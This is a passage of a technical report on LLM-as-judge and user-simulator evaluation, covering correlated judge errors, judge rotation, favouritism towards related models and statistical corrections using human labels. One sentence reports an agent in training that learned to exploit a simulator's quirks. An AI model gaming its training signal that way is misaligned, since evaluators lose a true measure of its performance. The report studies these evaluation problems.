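A panel cannot catch a fault that all its judges miss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so not every error is a clear mistake.

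### The effective number of judges

The usual measure of shared mistakes is the correlation between the judges' errors, $r$. Suppose two judges each misgrade 20 conversations out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would misgrade about 4 of the same conversations. If they misgrade 12 of the same conversations, $r$ is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ judges has an error variance of $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}[1+(k-1)r]$. An average of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

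$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Four judges with $r = 0.8$ count as 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here.

Correlations that high do occur. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured newer models on a more typical judging task, choosing the better of two answers.

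| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |

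These figures matter for significance tests. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a significant difference in 28% of simulated tests where counting each pair once did not. An evaluator should therefore average the judges' votes on each conversation, then treat each conversation as one data point.

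The effective number measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how accurate the judges are. Adding five weak open models to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number can also hide a cluster of judges that fail together. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels to simulate such a cluster, it rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority vote became less reliable.

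A correlation measured on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. In Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors of all 36 pairs of judges (0.60). *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated from the target on 62 tasks. Claude's and Gemini's deviations were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of the other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

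### Why models from different developers make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early study of the question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer. They did not use plain agreement because it is high for any two accurate models, which usually both choose the right answer.

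On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more often than these random baselines.

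After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that two models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect than the developer on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Checking how often models give the same wrong answer could reveal ties that developers have not disclosed.

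The researchers then used some of the models as judges. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also uses the models' confidence. Their score, CAPA, is

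$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both choose the right answer 49% of the time and the same wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they agree 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5.

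Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

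Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. If the trend continues, panels of the best judges will become less independent as the judges improve.

Work from 2026 supports the link between capability and correlated errors, and casts more doubt on developer names as a guide to independence. Hossain and colleagues found that the average error correlation among leading models was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family were slightly more correlated than judges from different families (0.44 against 0.39). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9,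 partly because the panel was smaller.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA also counts agreement on right answers. Their measure counts only cases where at least one model is wrong, and uses the other models' answers to adjust for tempting wrong options. Shared errors were still more common than chance would predict. To predict these errors without an answer key, they compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts in pairs, since a compression program shortens two texts more effectively together if they share patterns. After a correction for letter frequencies, the pairs with the least in common had about half as many excess shared errors as the pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity of meaning barely predicted shared errors. An evaluator could use the compression test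 to shortlist judges, though Tieman and Markou did not test whether this improves a panel.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) connect shared errors to judging more directly in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. Across 18 models from six families, judges were more likely to approve wrong answers from models that shared their mistakes on easy questions (a correlation of 0.51). Estimates of shared mistakes from biology and psychology questions predicted these approvals on law and business questions, and somewhat less well on mathematics (0.44). None of these studies used conversations, where shared errors may be more or less common.

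### Does a panel beat its best judge?

A panel of judges is often no more accurate than its best single judge. Kohli's nine judges together were right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On a second set, the panel was 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every three-judge panel from its five best small models, and the best of the ten panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median of three or four judges on seven sets of graded answers, and the median was not clearly more accurate than the best judge on any of them.

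Weighting the votes helps little when the judges share errors. The weighting methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, apart from one unstable method that made some results worse. Kuai and colleagues saw a larger gain when they weighted three judges by their accuracy, which raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%. Accuracy rose only to 88.2% when they also gave less weight to judges that shared errors with the assistant or with each other.

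An evaluator needs trusted labels to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel protects against choosing a bad judge, such as GPT-4o-mini in INFUSE. But a panel can't be relied on to separate close candidates, and averaging four judges did not help Bodhwani and colleagues do so. Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

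Five judges are probably enough. In Kohli's data, five reached 90% of the effective number that nine did.

### Ways of assigning the judges

| Assignment | Gradings per conversation, with *k* judges | Effect of strictness | Favour from a related judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges grade everything and the evaluator averages | *k* | Equal for all assistants | Shrinks to 1/*k* |
| All judges grade everything and the majority decides | *k* | Equal for all assistants | Counts only when the others split |
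| Each assistant's relatives sit out | Fewer than *k* | Differs between assistants | Disappears |
| Judges take turns | 1 | Equal, if all assistants get the same schedule | Shrinks to 1/*k* |

#### Taking turns

CyclicJudge, the method of Zhu and colleagues, assigns judges in rotation:

1. Choose the judges and put them in a fixed order.
2. Shuffle the tasks, so that no judge gets all the tasks on one topic.
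3. Give each answer to the next judge in the order, and return to the first judge after the last.
4. Let the rotation run on from one task to the next, so that every judge grades almost the same number of answers.
5. Average the scores.

If five judges split 80 tasks evenly, with one answer per task, each judge grades 16 answers. A judge that scores half a point above the panel's average raises the overall average by 0.1, and the harsher judges cancel this out. But if all five judges are too generous, the average will be too high.

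Choosing a judge at random for each answer takes as many gradings as rotating the judges, but one assistant may by chance draw more lenient judges than another. With five gradings per question on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, rotation reduced the variance of the scores by 27% to 40% compared with random choice. Random choice ranked the wrong assistant first in 33% of simulated tests, compared with 20% for rotation. On simulated therapy sessions, random choice, rotation and using all five judges always ranked the same assistant first.

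Zhu and colleagues say rotation costs the same as a single judge, which is true if each conversation is graded once. For larger budgets they count only gradings, but five gradings in rotation require five new answers, while a full panel needs one. The difference matters when each answer is a simulated conversation. At ProactBench's rates of about 50 cents per conversation and 4 cents per grading, generating one therapy session and having all five judges grade it would cost about 70 cents, while generating five sessions and having one judge grade each would cost about $2.70.

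Based on the published variances for GPT-5.2, the part of the error that rotation and full panels affect has a variance of 0.088 for the single session and 0.051 for the five. Spending $2.70 on full panels would pay for almost four sessions and reduce the variance to about 0.023. Rotation is therefore better when an evaluator can afford only one grading per conversation, and the full panel is better when conversations are the main expense.

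#### Leaving out relatives

Excluding related judges looks like the cleanest solution, but it gives each assistant a different panel. If the excluded judge is unusually lenient or harsh, its strictness re-enters the comparison. The MT-Bench averages that Zhu and colleagues published make it possible to calculate the effect:

| Assistant | All five judges | Own judge left out | Own judge left out, strictness corrected |
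|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |

Gemini falls from first place to third when each assistant's own judge is excluded. But this removes the most lenient of the five judges from Gemini's scores and the harshest from GPT's. The Gemini judge gave an average of 8.99 across all assistants, and the GPT judge gave 7.55. The last column estimates one quality for each assistant and one strictness for each judge, using only scores from unrelated judges, and Gemini ranks first again.

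A simpler correction is to compare two assistants using only judges unrelated to either. Gemini then leads GPT by 0.16 points and Claude by 0.09. These leads are about as large as the margins of error, so the three are close to tied. Gemini's drop to third place came from the makeup of the panel.

The correction assumes that a judge is equally strict with every assistant. This assumption failed for the weakest assistant, Qwen 2.5 7B, which the GPT and Claude judges marked down far more than the Qwen judge did. An evaluator who excludes related judges should publish the scores with and without the exclusion.

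### Rotating the simulated user

The same idea applies to user simulators. With three simulators from different model families, the first plays the customer in task 1, the second in task 2, and so on, and every assistant gets the same schedule. This takes no more conversations than using one simulator, and each assistant talks to a simulator from its own family in at most a third of them.

If the judges rotate in step with the simulators, each simulator will always meet the same judge. Changing the judge only after every simulator has had a turn covers all nine pairings in nine tasks. Excluding related simulators would cause the same problem as excluding related judges, and probably a worse one, given how much a single assistant's score changed with the choice of simulator in Jain and Sandhu's study.

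Nobody seems to have tested rotating simulators the way Zhu and colleagues tested rotating judges, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measured how much an AI agent improves when it can work with a person, played by a model. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gain was 11.7 points when GPT-4.1 also played the person and averaged 19.4 points with three other simulators. Relying on a single simulator can misstate the size of an effect, and here the gain was smallest when the same model played both roles. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulator learned to exploit its quirks, while one trained with a more random version of the same model was more robust. The paper suggests mixing simulators from different models as future work.

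*EIBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants manage people's emotions, shows that rotating between simulators would not remove the errors they share. Its rankings correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 when Qwen simulated the user and 0.70 when DeepSeek did. People ranked first and second two assistants that both simulators had placed in the middle, and they ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 several places lower than the simulators had. Human raters disliked Claude's habit of speaking as an outside helper and Kimi's of inserting its inner thoughts, and both simulators seem to have given these habits less weight. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with 31 simulators, which as a group gave more information up front than people do and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong.

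## Anchoring the result in human labels and human conversations

To find an error that every judge and simulator shares, an evaluator needs a *human anchor*, a sample of human labels or human conversations for checking or correcting the automatic scores.

### When the grader is part of the system

The clearest case of circular scores differing from human ones comes from document retrieval, which means finding documents that answer a query and ranking the best first. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) examined the 60 best systems from a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running series of tests for search technology. Human assessors and UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model, had both graded the documents for relevance. The researchers could therefore score each system once with each set of grades, using NDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when a list is in the best possible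 order.

UMBRELA's grades and people's grades produced similar rankings of the systems as submitted. Kendall's τ was 0.84, which means the two rankings ordered 8% of system pairs differently. One of the systems whose rank differed already had a language-model grader built into it, and it scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with people's.

The researchers then re-sorted every system's documents by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists with those same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, which would leave almost no room for improvement. With the human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Over all 60 systems, τ fell to 0.63, meaning the two sets of grades ranked 18% of system pairs in opposite orders. Among the top 20, τ was 0.44, and the orders differed for about 28% of pairs.

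Re-sorting did improve the lists by human standards, so UMBRELA is useful as part of a search system, but it can't grade a system that contains it.

Circularity probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement among the top systems. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis, apparently from the same track, in which τ fell from 0.89 for all 75 systems to 0.51 for the top 20 without any re-sorting. The judges in *GAUGE* also had trouble with close pairs.

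The experiment is also an extreme case, because the systems received the grader's actual verdicts on the documents it would grade. An assistant from the judge's family shares only the judge's training. An assistant that drafts five replies and sends the one the judge's model rates highest would be a closer parallel to the experiment. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in retrieval, where two researchers built a system by copying the grader's method, without access to its verdicts. The system consistently scored higher with automatic grades than with human ones.

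### Correcting the judge with a labelled sample

If people label some of the conversations, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error and remove it from the score. One way is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator adds the average gap between them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{H} - \bar{J})_{\text{labelled}}$$

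Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 conversations (80%). People label 200 of them and pass 144 (72%), while the judge passed 159 of the same 200 (79.5%). The human pass rate minus the judge's is −7.5 points, so the corrected pass rate for all 1,000 is 80 − 7.5 = 72.5%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) calls this gap a rectifier.

The 72% from the human labels is also an unbiased estimate. Adding the judge's verdicts on the 800 conversations that people didn't label only makes the estimate more precise, and the gain can be modest. On one group of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), earlier versions of the method gave confidence intervals 93% as wide as those from human labels alone, and the paper's own version gave intervals 85% as wide. Getting the same improvements by adding human labels instead would take about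 16% and 38% more labels, respectively.

The labelled sample has to be random. If an evaluator looks at the scores first and then labels the conversations that seem most doubtful, the gap between the scores and the human labels in that sample won't apply to the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next.

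The other correction suits pass-or-fail verdicts, and epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to adjust disease rates for imperfect tests. It needs two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of truly successful conversations that the judge passes. *Specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of failed conversations that it fails. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate $p$ is made up of successes it passed and failures it missed:

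$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and derive a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$. They also show an advantage over prediction-powered inference. The formula still works when the labelled sample contains a different share of failures from the full test, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator can therefore seek out failures to label, which helps when they are rare.

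Neither correction works if the judge reports no faults at all. Zhang and colleagues, whose judge missed most of the recurring faults in the coffee-ordering agent, point out that a reported fault rate of 0% can't be used to estimate the true rate unless people also check some conversations. They estimate that calibrating their judge would take about 200 human-labelled turns.

### Why each assistant needs its own labels

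A judge's error rates can differ between assistants, such as when it favours its relatives. In an invented example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for two assistants, but is more likely to pass a failure by its relative, A, than one by the unrelated B.

| | Assistant A (related) | Assistant B (unrelated) | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 74% | 6.0 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
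| Corrected with each assistant's own specificity | 72.7% | 72.0% | 0.7 |
| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 0.7 | 76.9% | 67.7% | 9.2 |

For A, the formula gives (0.80 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or 72.7%. In 1,000 conversations, A succeeds in 727, and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 (40%) of the 273 failures, for a total of 800. B succeeds in 720, but the judge passes only 56 of its failures. Nearly all of A's lead therefore comes from the judge passing more of its failures.

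An evaluator who pools the labels for both assistants gets a specificity of about 0.7, and the correction enlarges the false lead. As Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, when two assistants share one set of error rates, the specificity in the numerator cancels out of the difference. The corrected lead is then the raw lead divided by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which here gives 6 / 0.65 = 9.2 points. This divisor is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so the correction enlarges the whole raw lead, including any part due to favouritism.

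Pooling also harms prediction-powered inference, though less badly. The judge scores A 7.3 points higher than humans do, and B 2.0 points higher. Subtracting the average difference of 4.6 points from both scores leaves A's 6-point lead unchanged. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes the same distinction in its simulations between a constant bias, which shifts every group's scores equally, and a differential bias, which favours one group.

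In a real case from Fiedler's paper, two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered difficult multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology (points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
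|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with labels for Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with labels for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model | +14.2 | +13.3 |

With labels for Qwen only, the correction roughly doubled or tripled an error that already pointed the wrong way. Separate labels fixed the direction only for prediction-powered inference, and that estimate was still too high. The separate Rogan–Gladen corrections had intervals around 100 points wide. These judges were poor at the task, and in such cases Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the estimator with the best-looking answer.

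A judge's error rate can differ between assistants for reasons other than model family. Gemma 4 31B rejected about a quarter of the correct answers from its relative Gemma 3 12B, but only 2.5% of Qwen's. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either family, also rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1.2% of Qwen's. Something in how Gemma 3 wrote out its reasoning seems to have led both judges to reject correct answers. This is a reason to label each assistant's conversations separately, even when the judge is unrelated to all of the assistants.

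Testing whether the judge's error rates differ between models is not a reliable way to decide whether a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the two models in the judge's overall quality ($q_0 + q_1 - 1$), yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a confidently estimated deficit of 5.7 or 8.9 points.

### How many labels it takes

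Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide when the judge passes 30% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In the invented example, 200 labels for assistant A would include only about 55 failures, so the judge's specificity of 0.6 for A would have a margin of error of 0.13.

The standard error of A's success rate would be 3.2 points from the 200 human labels alone, 2.6 points with prediction-powered inference and 4.1 points with the Rogan–Gladen formula, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of conversations. The formula does worse than ignoring the judge because it divides the noise by 0.55. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat plain human labels, although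 Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Comparing two assistants takes more labels. With 200 labels each and prediction-powered inference, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of 3 points would take around 2,000 labels per assistant, though labelling both assistants on the same tasks should reduce that number.

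*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how imprecise a comparison can be with too few labels. It compared how often models made up facts under different follow-up prompts rather than comparing assistants, but the same statistics apply. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (a summary of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect scorer) of 0.916, but it raised false alarms in 2.6% of the clean responses under one prompt and 33.3% under another. Correcting one difference using separate error rates from 48 labelled responses per prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling 300 matched cases under both prompts and comparing the labels directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

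Crayton's labels came from another language model, so they show how far two models disagree but not which is right. But the lesson for a small labelling budget still applies. Directly comparing human labels on the same tasks is more useful than building a correction from a few dozen labels.

The labels also have to be independent of the judge. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it, even when it was wrong. They suggest including some deliberately wrong labels among those that people review, to see whether the reviewers object. The question labellers are asked matters as much as their independence, because Bodhwani and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with a conversation did not indicate whether the task had succeeded. For customer service, labellers should see the tool calls and the customer's goal.

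### Is a related judge fine if it matches people?

Many practitioners are less worried about related judges. The engineer Hamel Husain gives a typical view on his website in *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025). He writes that using one model as both assistant and judge is usually fine, because the two jobs differ and what matters is how well the judge's verdicts match people's. He says the judge should answer one narrow yes-or-no question, and the developer should measure its sensitivity and specificity on labelled examples not used to build it. If the match stays poor, the developer should try another model. Because adding a new provider can take a lot of work, he doesn't recommend using a different model from the start.

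This is mostly right for a company that tests a single assistant. The labels come from that assistant's conversations, so any leniency towards a model from the judge's own family shows up as low specificity, and the company can correct for it. A related judge with known error rates is better than an unrelated one that nobody has checked. Husain is also right to ask for agreement on individual verdicts. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, but agreement on single labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

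The argument that the judge does a different job is weaker. Reading code is a different job from writing it, yet in tests by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code far more often than other models' failing code.

The bigger problem arises when the company compares assistants. Suppose it has been using assistant B from the invented example and considers switching to A, which is from the same model family as the judge. Its human labels cover only B. After the switch, the pass rate rises from 74% to 80% and the judge's recorded error rates still look good, but customers are no better served. Husain's conditions should also require measuring the error rates again for every assistant in the comparison and after every change to the underlying model.

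It is unclear how often a judge matches people well enough. Husain reports, without giving figures, that developers can usually get a good enough match on narrow questions. The match is poor on open preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human choices in about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots, where guessing would give about 50%.

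Valence, a company whose AI system coaches people at work, adopted the opposite policy to Husain's. According to the case study in Dietz and colleagues' paper, judges preferred their own model's text, which inflated Valence's estimates of coaching quality compared with human assessments. The company now uses separate models to generate and score conversations, and also calibrates the scoring against human labels.

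### Why labels on simulated transcripts check only the judge

The methods so far correct the judge's verdicts on existing conversations. If a simulator wrote the user's half, even the best possible correction recovers only how people would rate those simulated conversations.

In the invented example from the start of the report, an unrelated judge found only half as many faults when the simulator was related to the assistant. Human labelers who made no mistakes would also find the fault in 6% of conversations instead of 12%. In the sum of terms, human labels remove the judge's strictness and every pairing term that includes the judge, but the simulator's strictness $U_u$ and its fit with the assistant $P_{au}$ remain.

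Labellers can spot some of a simulator's mistakes, such as a customer who accepts an unfinished refund, but they can't label a complaint that the simulated customer never made. Finding those missing complaints requires people to play the customer.

### What conversations with people have shown

*SimulatorArena* collected 909 conversations between people and language models on math tutoring and document writing. It tested how closely simulators' messages resembled people's and how well their ratings of assistants agreed with human ratings. The best simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. The researchers then used the best simulator for each task to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

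A correlation of 0.7 is high enough for simulators to be useful for a rough ranking. But it is only weak evidence about whether kinship biases the ratings, because a simulator can reach that correlation while overrating a few assistants from its own family. Testing for this bias would require splitting the ratings into related and unrelated simulator-assistant pairs and comparing each group with the human ratings.

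The study of τ-bench by Zhou and colleagues comes closer, because it held the assistant fixed and changed who played the customer. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Six of the 31 simulators were GPT models, and therefore relatives of the assistant. If kinship had helped, their results should have been further from the human ones than those of the Claude and Gemini simulators. Averaging the published figures by family gives this:

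| Simulators | Average gap from people in success rate (points) | Average gap from people in ratings (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Six GPT models (related to the assistant) | 15.6 | 26 |
| Six Claude models | 11.8 | 25 |
| Six Gemini models | 12.3 | 28 |

One old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was off by 34 points and raises the GPT average in the first column. Without it the average is 11.9, the same as for the other two families. The ratings column compares each simulator's ratings of the conversations with people's, and simulators from the assistant's own family don't stand out there either. Success rates differed by about 8 points even between groups of people, so a family effect of a few points could go undetected here, but a large one is unlikely.

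*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer assistant. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the customer, and the paper gives a figure of 63.6% with real people. The results with the three simulators differed by at most two percentage points, but all were about twenty points above the human figure. That figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues got with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the twenty-point gap may exist because GPT-5.5 is a better assistant than GPT-5.2. That wouldn't affect the comparison between the three simulators.

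Some simulators in the same experiment were harder for the assistant to work with than people were. Two small Qwen models that had not been trained as assistants lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by about 15 points. Models trained specifically to imitate users came within about 10 points of the human rate. Evaluators concerned about realism will probably gain more from a purpose-built simulator, or a check with people, than from switching to another developer's model.

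Zhou and colleagues' human conversations involved only one assistant. When they repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant and five simulators, the ranking of simulators by resemblance to people barely changed, but no people took part in that rerun. A related model can also filter the human conversations. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen theirs for quality and kept only those it passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject conversations with the tersest or most difficult customers, the human baseline is too easy, and GPT-5 belongs on the list of models in the evaluation.

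To measure a simulator's family effect against people, an evaluator needs human conversations with at least two assistants, one related to the simulator and one not. Suppose the related assistant succeeds in 80% of tasks with the simulator and 64% with people, and the unrelated one in 74% and 62%. The simulator inflates the first score by 16 points and the second by 12, so the estimated family effect is 4 points. With 200 human conversations per assistant, this design could reliably detect only effects of about 13 points or more. Detecting a 4-point effect would take roughly 2,300 human conversations per assistant, while Zhou and colleagues' entire study had 495.

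### What evidence each claim needs

Few evaluators can afford to collect thousands of human conversations, and most claims don't require them. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. The evaluator then reports whether the ranking and the main conclusions are the same with human users.

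How much evidence this smaller set must provide depends on the claim. A regression check compares two versions of one assistant, so the judge's strictness and much of its favouritism cancel out, unless the new version uses a different underlying model. Rankings of clearly different assistants are also fairly robust. Rahmani and colleagues compared 42 sets of automatic relevance grades and found that many preserved the order of the systems but disagreed about the scores. Ranking closely matched assistants or reporting absolute scores requires more evidence, as the *GAUGE* results showed.

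| Claim | What the simulated test needs | What people need to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Regression check: "The new version is no worse than the old one" | The same tasks, simulator and judge for both versions. Related models are acceptable if both versions are built on the same model. | Labels on a few dozen conversations from each version, including some that the judge passed. New error rates if the underlying model changes. |
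| Ranking: "A is clearly better than D" | At least two simulators from different developers for every assistant, and judges unrelated to the assistants or balanced across their families. | Conversations on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the order stays the same. |
| Close pair: "A is slightly better than B" | A simulator and judge unrelated to both, matched tasks, and a confidence interval for the difference. | Separate labels for each assistant, often a thousand or more. Conversations with both assistants if the simulator is related to either. Without these, the evaluator should call it a tie. |
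| Absolute score: "The assistant resolves 80% of requests" | A simulated score can only be provisional, even if several simulators agree on it. | Conversations between the assistant and its real users, graded by people or by a program, or by a judge corrected with labels from those same conversations. |
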